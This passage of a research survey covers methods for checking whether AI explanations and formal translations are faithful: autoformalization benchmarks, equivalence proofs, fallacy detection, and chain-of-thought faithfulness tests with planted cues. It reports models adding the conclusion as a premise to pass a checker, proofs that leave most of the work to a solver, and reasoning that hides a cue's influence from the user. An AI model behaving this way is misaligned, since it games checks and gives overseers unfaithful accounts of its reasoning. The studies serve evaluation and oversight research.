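| Herald | −1.8 | +1.6 | +1.6 | +1.1 |

The researchers conclude that Goedel detects and repairs crude errors more easily. But the program sometimes left a step true, for example by changing "17 is odd" to "13 is odd", and a faithful translation of such a step should be provable. Some of the increase may therefore be legitimate, although the other translators' figures rose much less on the same steps.

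### Several ways to make a false step provable

"Silent correction" suggests that the translator fixes the mistake, but FaithformBench's examples include several other faults with the same effect:

| Translator | Altered step | What the formal version states | Why it is provable |
|---|---|---|---|
| StepFun | 2 × 54 = 118 | 2 × 54 = 108 | The translator corrected the product. |
| GPT-5.2 | A line segment is 12 units long (it is 13) | 12 = 12 | The points and the distance calculation are gone. |
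| Claude Opus 4.7 | Change = amount paid + total cost | If change = amount paid + total cost, then change = amount paid + total cost | The conclusion is also a premise. |
| Kimina | If 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (it is 45) | The same claim, with x restricted to whole numbers | No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so anything follows. |
| Qwen Plus | 1/(n² + 5n + 4) = 1/((n + 2)(n + 3)) | The same equation, using whole-number division | Lean rounds each fraction down to 0. |

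The last two are particularly hard to notice because the formula looks almost identical to the original and differs in what kind of number a variable stands for. Checking that the premises can all be true together would catch the error in Kimina's translation, but none of the others.

Error induction often happens because the translation drops a condition. For example, one step was that the cubes of three numbers add up to 3, which is true because the numbers are the roots of a particular equation. Herald's translation included the condition that the numbers multiply to 1 but left out the equation. The prover then refuted the statement with 1, −1 and −1, which multiply to 1 but whose cubes add up to −1.

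### Why the score is only a lower bound

If a valid step becomes refutable or an invalid step becomes provable, the translation must have changed its meaning. The combined rate of these two errors is only a lower bound on how often a system is unfaithful, because a translation can change a step's meaning without changing the verdict. For example, a translator that turned every valid step into 1 + 1 = 2 and every invalid one into 1 + 1 = 3 would make neither error, even though it translated nothing.

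The test also fails to count a repair when the prover is too weak to prove the repaired statement, because the result is then inconclusive. The researchers recommend using the benchmark alongside other tests and not as a certificate of reliability.

### Proofs that assume most of what they should derive

An argument can also lose its content outside translation, as when a proof passes because it assumes the difficult part. *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs* (Wang, Miltner and Chen, 2026) measures how often this happens when models prove that two programs behave the same way.

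The study used 200 pairs of equivalent programs in two small languages invented for it. For each pair, the model divided the programs into matching fragments and stated what each pair of fragments does. For example, one claim might be that if x is equal in both programs before a loop, it is equal afterwards. The model could derive such a claim from the rules of the proof system or record it as an assumption. A checker tested whether the claims fitted together, and the solver cvc5 tested the remaining assumptions. A proof passed only if the solver confirmed them all.

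An accepted proof can therefore have true assumptions and a correct conclusion even if the model derived very little. Wang and colleagues exposed this by counting how much of the two programs the assumptions covered:

assumed share = (program statements covered by assumptions) / (all statements in both programs)

The first column of figures below comes from a separate task in which the models gave a verdict and explained it in ordinary language. The other columns describe each model's first attempt at a formal proof.

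| Model | Correct verdicts | Accepted proofs | Assumed share in accepted proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 100% | 94% | 16.3% |
| Opus-5.5 | 91% | 54.5% | 29.9% |
| GLM-5.3 | 86.5% | 53% | 77.4% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 78.5% | 40.5% | 93.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 97% | 40% | 94.1% |

Every pair was equivalent, so a model that always answered "equivalent" would have scored 100% for its verdicts. The accepted proofs are better evidence of reasoning, but 38 of Luna's 81 and 50 of Qwen's 80 contained no derivation and left the whole comparison to the solver.

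After the models received error reports from the checker and had chances to derive their remaining assumptions, the overall share of accepted proofs rose from 56.4% to about 80%. On the 146 tasks where both Sol and Luna had accepted proofs, assumptions covered 6.61% of the programs in Sol's proofs and 76.62% in Luna's. Sol needed no assumptions in 93 of these proofs, and Luna needed none in two.

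Acceptance rates can rise as the models derive less. Luna's first attempts passed on 28.6% of the simplest program pairs and 50.0% of the most complex. Excluding the proofs that derived nothing, the rates were 27.1% and 15.5%.

How much a model assumes also affects how strong the guarantee is. cvc5 checked loops only up to a fixed number of repetitions, whereas a derivation that uses the proof system's loop rule covers any number. Sol used that rule in 77.1% of its accepted first attempts, and Luna in 17.3%.

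Counting assumptions does not replace checking how the claims fit together. In 161 of Luna's first attempts, every assumption was true according to the solver, but 23 of these still contained a false link between claims. Usually, what the model had established about one fragment did not meet the conditions for the next.

### A certified theorem and a checked explanation

Formal verification can be extremely reliable when the aim is to establish a theorem. In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers, that he had found with the AI model Claude. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified four things:

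1. The formal statement of the hypothesis is correct.
2. The code compiles.
3. The theorem in the code is exactly that statement.
4. The proof is valid according to several independent checkers.

The formal statement of the Riemann Hypothesis was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts had examined it carefully. Two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it. Both facts address the problem of translation. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) also lists the axioms behind the five main theorems. They are Lean's three standard ones, so the proof relied on no extra axioms.

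Published formal statements are often wrong. *Ground False* audited 367 statements from ProofNet, a collection of mathematical problems paired with formal versions. It found that 104 were false and another 100 misrepresented the original problem, so 56% were unfaithful.

For a theorem, experts have to check the final statement and the definitions it uses, but not the millions of lines of formal proof that follow. In an explanation, however, each step is a claim that needs its own translation. Certifying the theorem shows that the conclusion is true, but doesn't show whether a particular prose argument for it is valid.

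Alpöge released the proof without a paper, as Maier noted in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Five days later, Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026) reported that the proof still lacked a complete human explanation. If a person or a model writes one, that explanation could contain an invalid step even though the theorem is true and the Lean proof is correct.

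Wang and colleagues observed this on a small scale. They asked Opus-5.5 about two versions of a program that draws a fractal. Both reset the variables x and y for every pixel, one at the end of a pixel and the other at the start of the next. Opus correctly answered that the programs were equivalent, but it claimed in its explanation that x and y each had the same value in both programs at the start of every pass through the main loop. In a sample run, however, x was 0 in one program and 5 in the other at the start of the second pass.

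Opus later produced a formal proof for the same pair. The proof distinguished the first pixel, the gap between pixels and the end of the run, and it passed every check, but it did not make the earlier explanation correct.

### Training translators on invalid steps

FaithformBench suggests training translators on invalid inputs so that they learn to preserve errors. This addresses the likely cause of silent correction, but the paper does not test it. The training data would need to pair faulty steps with formal versions that contain the same faults, and include enough valid steps to keep the translator from introducing errors of its own.

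*FormalRx* (2026) uses training data that combines correct formalisations with deliberately faulty ones, and labels the faults by type, such as a missing premise or a wrong conclusion. This could help a system recognise a bad translation, but it is different from teaching a translator to reproduce a mistake in the original step.

### Translating back into prose

Another remedy is to translate the formula back into ordinary language and compare the result with the original. In the helium argument, the reversed premise would become "everything colourless is a noble gas", which is visibly different from the original "every noble gas is colourless".

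*claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) found that a model translating a formula back into plain language should not see the original statement. A model that has seen "remove the first element of a list" may describe the formula that way even if it removes the last element. In the paper's system, one model describes the formula without seeing the original, and a second compares that description with the original without seeing the formula.

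They tested it on 3,234 pairs of requirements and formal statements in four formal languages. Their measure averages the share of faithful translations accepted and the share of unfaithful ones rejected. A single model that saw both the requirement and the formula, and had advice on what to look for, scored 83.0 to 88.9, depending on the language. The two-model system scored 4.2 to 6.0 points higher.

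Most of the gain came from accepting more of the faithful translations. In Lean, the system caught 88.4% of unfaithful translations, down from 95.9%, so it missed almost three times as many. That is a poor tradeoff if the main concern is silent correction. In a variant that also showed judges the formula, the benefit shrank as the judges got stronger, and the strongest judge gained almost nothing.

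*Formalizing Numerical Analysis* (2026) uses a more precise comparison, in which a judge decides whether the back-translation implies the original and whether the original implies the back-translation. The first test should expose silent correction, because a true statement cannot imply a false one. But the judge might accept the implication based on background knowledge that helium is a noble gas, and formal checking was supposed to remove that weakness.

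Comparing only formulas can miss a different kind of error. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) translates a statement into a formula, back into prose and into a second formula, then tests whether the formulas are equivalent. If the first translation corrects an error in the statement and the next two are accurate, both formulas will contain the correction and the test will pass. The method can add a check that compares the meanings of the two natural-language texts, which could reveal the correction.

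People can sometimes make that comparison themselves. In a study of *LeanSide* (2026), a system that checks students' proofs, the translator sometimes corrected small mistakes, such as a missing matrix operation. On 11 occasions, students noticed their mistake because the back-translation did not match what they had written.

### Limiting the assumptions

A system can also fix the premises before the model starts the proof, then reject any proof that adds to them. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) tested this with GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 on 303 logic problems in ordinary language. In one condition, the model translated the problem and wrote the proof together. In another, it translated the problem first, then had to write the proof without changing the translation.

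When the models handled translation and proof together, they usually admitted failure instead of forcing a proof, and Kim and colleagues found no systematic attempt to exploit the checker. When the translation was held fixed, GPT-5 added premises in 107 of 909 attempts, and comparing the two versions exposed the additions. Of the 105 the researchers analysed, 59 stated the conclusion as a premise.

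DeepSeek-R1 added a premise only once, but it made mistakes in the original translation that this comparison could not detect. In one problem, a premise gave the place where someone had won, while the conclusion was that they had won a particular event. Connecting the two required another premise, that the event took place there. DeepSeek-R1 translated the first premise as if it already named the event, which made the conclusion trivial. GPT-5 kept the place and the event separate, failed to find a proof, and added the conclusion as a premise, but then reported the answer as uncertain.

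Banning new premises would not catch the faulty translation of the helium argument either, because the translator changes a premise without adding one. For ordinary explanations, the ban would also reject many good arguments that leave premises unstated, which is why VeriCoT searches for those premises.

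## How can a step be checked when the evidence does not strictly prove the conclusion?

A child has a sore throat and a fever, and a throat swab tests positive for streptococcal bacteria. A doctor concludes that the bacteria are causing the illness. This is good reasoning, but it is not deductively valid, because some children carry these bacteria harmlessly and this child might be a carrier whose illness is caused by a virus. A logic solver would therefore reject the step. Most explanations in medicine, law, science and policy are also inductive, so a checker that required deductive validity would reject the good ones along with the bad.

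An argument of this kind is *inductively strong* if its conclusion is probable given that its premises are true. Suppose, with invented figures, that out of 100 children with a sore throat and a fever, 30 are ill because of the bacteria and 70 because of a virus, and that 7 of those 70 also carry the bacteria. If the test makes no mistakes, 37 children test positive, and the bacteria are to blame in 30 of them:

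P(bacteria are the cause | positive test) = 30 / (30 + 7) ≈ 81%

Suppose the child also has a cough and a runny nose, which point towards a virus. If the bacteria are the cause in only 10 of 100 such children, and 9 of the other 90 are carriers, the probability falls to 10/19, or 53%. The original premises are still true, but new evidence has weakened the argument, which cannot happen to a valid argument. An inductive argument must therefore consider all the relevant evidence available, which philosophers call the *principle of total evidence*. An explanation that reports the positive test but omits the cough could mislead even if every claim in it matched its source.

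### Warrants and critical questions

The philosopher Stephen Toulmin used the word *warrant* for the general assumption that justifies moving from evidence to a conclusion. The doctor's warrant is roughly that a child with these symptoms and a positive test usually has a streptococcal infection. A warrant can have exceptions, unlike the missing premises that make an incomplete argument valid. The doctor's warrant can be true in general and still lead to a false conclusion about a particular child.

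Other theorists have catalogued the common patterns of such arguments. According to *TRACE* (2026), a scheme for auditing the reasoning of AI agents, the best-known catalogue has about sixty patterns, each with a list of *critical questions* about where it tends to fail. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) uses the same questions to test models' moral reasoning, because they identify the conditions that would defeat an argument. For an appeal to expert opinion, one question is whether the person is an expert in the relevant field. *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection* (Singh, Pathak and Singh, 2026) contrasts an argument about the climate that cites a climatologist with the same argument citing a talk-show host. Both have the same pattern, but only the argument citing the climatologist meets this condition.

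Writers often leave the warrant unstated, so a checker has to reconstruct it. *WarrantScore* (2026) describes an earlier study in which two experts accepted 61.7% of the warrants that GPT-4 wrote for existing arguments, compared with 45.5% of those written by people. The experts accepted a warrant if it explained how the evidence supports the conclusion, was not trivial and had to hold for the inference to work, even if they disagreed with it. The study shows that a model can often identify what an argument assumes, but it does not show whether the model can tell if the assumption is true.

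### Rebuilding an argument to expose its hidden premise

Glockner, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *MISSCI*, reconstructed false health claims that cite a credible publication as proof. They started with 527 articles by the fact-checking organisation HealthFeedback. Annotators examined 8,695 links in these articles and found 208 that led to a misrepresented publication. Three master's students, two in biology and one in linguistics, then rebuilt the arguments. The finished dataset, Missci, has 184 of them, each in this form:

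p₀ + h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ ⇒ false claim

Here p₀ accurately states one of the publication's findings, and each h is a hidden premise that the claim needs but the publication does not justify. The arrow means "strongly supports", not "proves", because scientific evidence rarely proves a claim. Each hidden premise bridges one gap in the reasoning and is labeled with one of nine kinds of fallacy. Each argument has one to five gaps, and there are 435 gaps in total.

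One of the claims is that hydroxychloroquine cures COVID-19. The cited study, from 2005, did find that a similar drug, chloroquine, reduced infection with a coronavirus. In a follow-up, Glockner, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Grounding Fallacies Misrepresenting Scientific Publications in Evidence*, reproduce the relevant passage, which reports that high concentrations of the drug inhibited infection by up to 90–94%. Getting from this result to the claim takes three further assumptions:

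| What the study tested | What the claim assumes | Fallacy |
|---|---|---|
| Cells in a laboratory | The results carry over to people, because the human body is made of cells. | Composition |
| SARS-CoV-1, an earlier coronavirus | The virus that causes COVID-19 responds in the same way. | False equivalence |
| Chloroquine | Hydroxychloroquine has the same effect. | False equivalence |

Writing out the assumptions shows a reader exactly what to dispute and how much the study supports. Related drugs and related viruses sometimes behave alike, and success in cells can be a reason to run a trial. Concluding that hydroxychloroquine was worth testing against COVID-19 would therefore need much weaker assumptions than concluding that it is a cure.

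Almost any use of a study involves some generalisation, and a determined critic could find a gap in every argument, so the annotators recorded only the gaps that the fact-checkers had raised. The reconstruction is also not meant to show what the person who made the argument was thinking. Someone who had only skimmed the chloroquine study, for example, might not have known that it used cells. Missci identifies what the argument needs once all the relevant content of the publication is taken into account, so it tests the quality of the reasoning and not its faithfulness.

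### Models that find a fallacy in everything

The original experiments used models that are now several generations old. Researchers gave GPT-4 the claim, the accurate premise and the fact that exposed a gap, and asked it to write the hidden premise and name the fallacy. Its first choice of fallacy matched the annotators' in at most 31.7% of cases, but it could often state the faulty assumption. People who read a sample of its answers estimated that 87% of the premises it wrote with its better prompt bridged the gap. When the researchers supplied the hidden premise, GPT-4 named the right fallacy up to 77.1% of the time.

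In *MisSynth*, Poliakov and Shvai (2025) later trained small models on artificial examples of this easier task. The best, Mistral Small 3.2, reached a macro-F1 of 71.8, compared with 64.9 for GPT-4 without such training. Poliakov and Shvai did not test whether their models could write the hidden premise.

Naming a fallacy is useful only if the argument contains one. Every argument in Missci does, so the dataset doesn't test whether models also report fallacies in sound arguments. In preliminary experiments for the follow-up, models reported fallacies for 85–99% of false claims, but also for 78–99% of true ones. The models had been asked which fallacies applied, without being asked whether there were any.

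When Glockner and colleagues instead asked whether the claims were true, the models made the opposite mistake. GPT-4 accepted 3.6% of the false claims when it relied on memory and 27.4% after reading the relevant passages from the misrepresented studies. For Llama 3, the figure rose from 8.3% to 44.4%. The passages were genuine and included the details that expose the gaps, but they made the false claims more convincing to the models.

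Singh and colleagues investigated the false alarms with newer models. They suspected that fallacy detectors recognise the pattern of an argument and not whether someone has used it badly. Existing benchmarks could not reveal this, because their "no fallacy" examples are mostly remarks, opinions and arguments of unrelated kinds. Of 183 such examples from four benchmarks, only three were good arguments with the same pattern as a fallacy. So the researchers had a model write good arguments of this kind. Three annotators checked 72 of them and judged 67 valid, in the everyday sense of "not fallacious". The table gives the percentage of acceptable texts that each detector called fallacious:

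| Detector | The benchmark's own examples | Good arguments with a fallacy's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT, trained on the benchmark | 16.6 | 58.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53.9 | 66.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.1 | 37.6 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 32.5 | 33.0 |

These rates depend on how the question is asked. When the researchers asked the three general models only whether a text was fallacious, without giving them a list of fallacy types, all three flagged the good arguments less often than they flagged the benchmark's examples.

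A second comparison is more reliable. For each fallacy, Singh and colleagues also produced arguments on the same topics with a different pattern. All four detectors applied the fallacy's name more often to good arguments that shared its pattern than to these arguments, by 25.5 to 45.6 percentage points. A sound appeal to an expert is therefore at particular risk of being called an "appeal to authority". The gap was narrower for Sonnet 5 than for the smaller Haiku 4.5, but was still 31 points.

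### Missing warrants in long reports

Missci's arguments fit in a few lines. *ReportLogic* examines research reports that models write from many sources, and asks whether a reader can follow and check the reasoning. It has eight criteria in three groups:

- **The whole report:** it takes a clear position on the question, each section contributes to the argument, and no statements contradict each other.
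- **The flow of ideas:** the report introduces concepts before using them, and each passage builds on the one before.
- **The support for conclusions:** the evidence is relevant and sufficient, the warrants are explicit, and the report states its uncertainty and any important counterarguments.

Four models wrote reports on questions from existing benchmarks and from the websites Quora and Zhihu. Three annotators then compared each of 1,572 pairs of reports on the same question, judging them on every criterion and overall, and the majority decided. To guide the annotators, another model read both reports in each pair and wrote specific instructions for each criterion, including a question to answer, the passages to inspect, and examples of good and bad reasoning.

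One losing report concerned the market for cell lysis devices, which break cells open so that laboratories can analyse their contents. It stated that growth in the biomedical industry had increased demand for the devices, and that government policy had helped too. Neither statement explains how, though both sound like professional analysis. The researchers explain that a growing industry processes more samples, so laboratories need to break open more cells. Existing equipment then becomes a bottleneck, and laboratories buy more of it. A reader could check each of these steps.

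Another report advised someone considering leaving a job for a funded PhD at Princeton. It described the financial and psychological risks, then used the phrase "from a career development perspective" to move on to a list of long-term benefits. The transition read smoothly, but the report never explained how to weigh the risks against the benefits. It could have proposed a condition under which the risks would be acceptable, such as having enough savings to cover a certain number of months of expenses.

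A missing warrant may still be true. Many readers would accept that a growing industry buys more equipment, and the report's conclusion may be correct. The criterion measures whether readers can inspect the reasoning, which they must do before they can judge whether it is good.

To test automatic judges, the researchers took 300 reports and made damaged copies, for example by removing a warrant. OpenAI's o3 was relatively likely to miss this kind of damage. The researchers suggest that models trained for reasoning infer the missing link and then fail to penalise its absence, much as judges of mathematical solutions sometimes supply a missing premise. Making a report longer without adding content was the most consistently effective way to win a judge's preference. The researchers also trained a judge, LogicJudge, which chose the same report as the human majority in 73% to 75% of pairs, compared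 with 63% to 72% for GPT-5. A choice counted only if the judge made it whichever report came first.

### Checking a step in four stages

Together, these works suggest a procedure for checking an inductive step:

1. Name the evidence that the explanation relies on.
2. State the warrant that connects the evidence to the conclusion.
3. Look for an exception to the warrant, and for relevant evidence that the explanation omits.
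4. Decide whether the explanation states its conclusion more strongly than the evidence allows.

Suppose a model reads the medical notes of the child with the sore throat and writes, "The swab was positive for streptococci, so the bacteria are definitely causing the illness."

| Stage | Result |
|---|---|
| Evidence | A sore throat, a fever and a positive swab |
| Warrant | A child with these symptoms and a positive swab usually has a streptococcal infection. |
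| Exceptions and omissions | Some children carry the bacteria harmlessly. The notes also record a cough and a runny nose, which the explanation does not mention. |
| Strength | "Definitely" is too strong. "The bacteria may be causing the illness, but a virus is also possible" would be reasonable. |

The evidence is accurate, the warrant is acceptable, and the bacteria may be the cause. The faults are the omission and the word "definitely", and the checker would miss both if it looked only at the model's sentence.

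The third stage is the hardest, because no search can rule out every exception. A checker can use the critical questions for a pattern of argument to decide where to start and when to stop. In law and administration, written rules often list the exceptions, so researchers can measure how often models overlook them. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) did this in *RGDT-Bench* for decisions about policies, contracts, regulations and basketball transactions. In one of their examples, two explanations reach the correct decision to reject a claim. The first rejects it for missing a deadline, although a valid waiver had excused the delay. The second notes the waiver and rejects the claim because the policy does not cover it.

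Across six models, an average of 40.2% of correct decisions came with an incomplete justification. An explanation could count as incomplete for omitting a required condition, even if the grounds it gave were enough to settle the case. The best of 18 existing evaluators scored only 57.3% at ranking complete justifications above incomplete ones, where guessing scores 50%. A model that Zhao and colleagues trained for this task scored 69.2%.

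None of these studies tested all four stages together, so how well the whole procedure works is unknown.

### Do people agree enough for this to be measurement?

If trained readers cannot agree on what is wrong with an argument, a score based on their labels may reflect little more than opinion. The studies report the following levels of agreement. Perfect agreement is 1 on every scale, but the scales treat chance agreement differently, so small differences between rows mean little.

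| Study | Judgement | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Glockner and colleagues (Missci) | Which fallacy bridges a gap | 0.52 (Krippendorff's alpha) |
| *ReportLogic* | Which report is better, with no criteria | 0.37 (Fleiss' kappa) |
| *ReportLogic* | Which report is better, with specific instructions | 0.71 (Fleiss' kappa) |
| Singh and colleagues | Whether an argument is acceptable | 0.69 (Gwet's AC1) |
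| Zhao and colleagues | Whether a justification is complete (experts' combined verdict against automatic labels) | 0.74 (Cohen's kappa) |

Annotators' agreement on Missci is modest, but some of their disagreement is harmless because one fault can have several correct descriptions. For example, the dataset includes the claim that COVID-19 vaccines inhibit DNA repair. The claim rests on a study of the virus's spike protein, whereas the vaccines lead the body to make its own version of the protein. One annotator could label this gap ambiguity, because the argument uses "spike protein" for two different things, while another could label it false equivalence, because the argument assumes the two proteins behave alike. Glockner and colleagues therefore allowed alternative labels, and recorded 550 for the 435 gaps.

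This reply covers disagreements about what to call a gap, but not failures to notice one. On average, a single annotator found 72.5% of the gaps in the final version of an argument. The annotators worked from articles that explained what was wrong, and the final version was compiled from their own answers. A single reader starting from the study itself would probably miss more gaps, so there is good reason to use several readers.

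Clear criteria also reduce disagreement. In ReportLogic, fixed definitions of the eight criteria raised agreement from 0.37 to 0.67. The specific instructions might have raised agreement artificially, because the model that wrote them had read both reports and could have hinted at the better one, but the fixed definitions could not contain such hints. Agreement on warrants was 0.73 with either kind of guidance. Agreement was lowest on whether a report contradicts itself, at 0.42 even with the specific instructions, although contradiction might seem the most objective of the criteria. Disagreement is not limited to inductive arguments, since REVEAL's annotators also often disagreed about whether a step followed from the earlier ones.

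High agreement would still not guarantee correct verdicts. For example, three annotators who did not know about harmless carriers could all agree that a positive swab establishes the cause of a sore throat.

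## Does the explanation predict what the model does when the question changes?

A researcher can test whether a model's explanation is faithful by asking the model a related question. If a model says helium is a noble gas because it is colourless, and that is its actual reason, it should also call nitrogen a noble gas, since nitrogen is colourless too. The researcher can ask about nitrogen and compare the answer with this prediction, without judging whether the explanation is a good argument.

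The choice of question matters. Suppose that the model gives the invalid argument about helium from earlier sections, with its premise that every noble gas is colourless, but actually relies on memory:

| Gas in the new question | Answer the explanation implies | Answer from memory |
|---|---|---|
| Neon (colourless, a noble gas) | Noble gas | Noble gas |
| Nitrogen (colourless, not a noble gas) | Noble gas | Not a noble gas |
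| Chlorine (yellow-green, not a noble gas) | Not a noble gas | Not a noble gas |

Although the explanation is unfaithful, a reader who trusted it would predict the model's answers correctly for every gas except nitrogen, which is two of the three.

### Scoring the predictions

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, use the term *counterfactual simulatability* for how well an explanation lets a reader infer the model's answers to related questions. Their main measure is the share of those answers that the reader infers correctly:

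precision = (answers inferred correctly) / (questions for which the explanation implies an answer)

The denominator includes only questions whose answers the explanation implies. For example, it leaves out the question of whether pigs can use chopsticks if the explanation is "omnivores can eat meat", but includes it if the explanation is "omnivores can use chopsticks", which implies that pigs can. Readers may use common knowledge, such as the fact that pigs are omnivores, but have to follow the explanation wherever it applies.

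In one case, GPT-4 said that it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because people in Morocco do not commonly eat pork. A reader would expect the same answer about pork belly, but GPT-4 said that pork belly is not hard to find there. On yes-or-no questions, the precision of explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 was only about 80%. Precision also did not correlate with how plausible people found the explanations, so training a model to write explanations that people like may not make them more predictive.

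As the three gases illustrate, a reader can make many correct predictions without a faithful explanation. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* therefore compares a reader's accuracy with and without the explanation, and divides the improvement by the largest improvement possible:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 85%, the normalised gain is 0.05/0.20, or 25%. A negative value means the explanation misled the reader.

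The study covered 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and 7,000 pairs of questions. Most asked for a prediction about a person from a short profile, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and the second question in each pair differed from the first in one or two details. Five models, some of them among the 18, acted as readers and predicted how the model being explained would answer the second question. Explanations from all 18 models improved these predictions, with normalised gains of 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations helped more than those from other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger.

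However, in 5% to 15% of cases all five readers made the wrong prediction after seeing the explanation. One such case was a traffic dilemma in which staying on course would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to stay on course, and explained that it would avoid taking active measures when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, the model chose to swerve. It answered each version only once, so chance may have played a part, but Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly here.

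### Planting a cue and looking for it in the explanation

An older test adds something to the question that should not affect the answer, then checks whether the explanation mentions it. Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026). They added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer attributed to an authority, and found that these features changed models' answers but did not appear in their chains of thought.

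Young applied the test to 12 reasoning models with openly available weights. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a cue and then with each of six cues that pointed to a wrong answer. A cue counted as influential if the model switched to the answer the cue suggested. Five of the cues added text to the question, and these produced 10,276 influenced answers. The sixth only reordered the options. Young used two methods to measure how often the reasoning acknowledged the cue. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the cue. In the second, any reasoning that contained certain key phrases counted as an acknowledgment, and a panel of three other models judged the rest.

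| What the cue claimed | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to key phrases and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata lists this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer from the key without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |
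| All five | 69.7% | 82.6% |

By Sonnet's verdicts, the rate for individual models ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and had little relation to their size.

The professor cue has the highest rate by one method and the second lowest by the other. A chain can contain the key phrase because it repeats the professor's opinion, but still argue for the answer on other grounds. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), a companion study of the same answers, found that the choice of method changed one model's rate by 30.6 percentage points. The wording of the cues probably matters too. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 is 74.8%, while *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) reported 39%. Young attributes the difference partly to more explicit cues and a broader definition of acknowledgement.

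Someone who reads only the final answer would learn even less. In a rougher comparison based on keywords, the cue appeared in the model's reasoning for about 87.5% of the influenced answers, but in the text meant for the user for only 28.6%. Young interprets this gap as suppression, but it could also arise because final answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning.

### Training models to write more predictive reasoning

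Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, turned the test into a training signal. Their method has four stages:

1. Add a cue to a question, and have the model answer with and without it.
2. Show the first question, chain of thought and answer to a second model, the *simulator*, which predicts the answer without the cue.
3. If the simulator is wrong, have the original model rewrite its chain to state the cue's influence, and test the new version. Allow up to ten attempts.
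4. Train the model to make chains that led to a correct prediction more likely and chains that misled the simulator less likely.

Leaving out a small constant that keeps the calculation stable, the quantity that training minimises is

loss = −R log P(good chain) − 0.4 R log(1 − P(bad chain))

Each probability is the joint probability of the chain and its answer. The weight R depends on whether reading the chain helped or harmed the simulator's prediction, compared with seeing only the answer.

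The cues in training changed about 35% of gpt-oss-120b's answers on a set of general-knowledge questions, so a simulator that always predicted "no influence" would be right 65% of the time. Hase and Potts therefore report a measure called the G-mean:

G-mean = √(share of influenced answers detected × share of uninfluenced answers cleared)

A simulator that always predicted "no influence" would have a G-mean of 0. Training raised gpt-oss-120b's G-mean by 31 to 48 points on four sets of questions about logic, ethics and law. On the logic questions, the share of influenced answers the simulator detected rose from 12% to 87%, and its false alarm rate stayed below 3%. The improvement carried over to cues the model had not seen in training. Telling a model exactly how the researchers would test its reasoning helped too, but much less than training did.

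Training helped less with cues that argue against an answer, such as a programmer's comment calling an option incorrect. It raised Qwen3-235B's G-mean from 34% to 72% for cues in favour of an answer, but only from 53% to 57% for cues against one.

The gains were also small when Hase and Potts replaced the cues with ordinary changes to the question, such as asking about "least" instead of "most". The benefit of reading the chain rose from 1.5 to 2.4 percentage points on the logic questions, and from 1.5 to 3 on one of the two sets of ethics questions. On the other ethics set and the legal questions, the simulator improved only because the model's answers became easier to predict without the chain, and on general-knowledge questions it did not improve. Hase and Potts trained separately on cues and on ordinary changes, and the gains from one did not carry over to the other.

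### Causes that nobody planted

A test with planted cues covers only the influences that researchers think of, and *Faithfulness as Information Flow* points out that someone has to design each test for its setting. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) instead looks for unexpected behaviour in models' responses to real users' prompts. When the system finds some, an AI agent edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measures how often the behaviour recurs.

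One prompt gave Qwen3-8B a list of 14 television shows and asked for a story about two of them. With *Phineas and Ferb* first in the list, the model chose it in all 30 responses, and its chain of thought attributed the choice to the show's popularity. With the show last, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses, about the rate expected from picking two shows at random.

Karvonen and colleagues then tested whether models' explanations help a reader predict the effects of such edits. Five models acted as readers, the strongest of which was Claude Opus 4.8. They had to separate edits that changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points from edits that changed it by at most 15. Explanations from two Qwen models did not help any of the five readers.

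This appears to contradict *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, but the tasks are very different. Karvonen and colleagues suggest a model may find it easier to explain a classification based on a short list of facts than an odd response to an open-ended prompt. Their system also selects unexpected behaviour, which probably favours cases the model cannot explain well. Strong readers could already predict many of the effects from the conversation alone.

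The researchers also trained the two models on the results of the edits. On yes-or-no questions about whether a particular edit would change their behaviour, the trained models did about as well as Opus 4.8 did from reading the same conversation. Their free-form explanations of the behaviour were confident and specific but often wrong, and they helped weak readers while misleading strong ones.

### A true reason may not be enough

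So far, models have been explaining their own decisions, and nobody can directly observe how a model reached a decision. Arunkumar V (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, avoids this difficulty by having language models explain decisions determined by written rules. A program can apply the rules exactly, so it can calculate whether changing the facts an explanation cites would change the decision.

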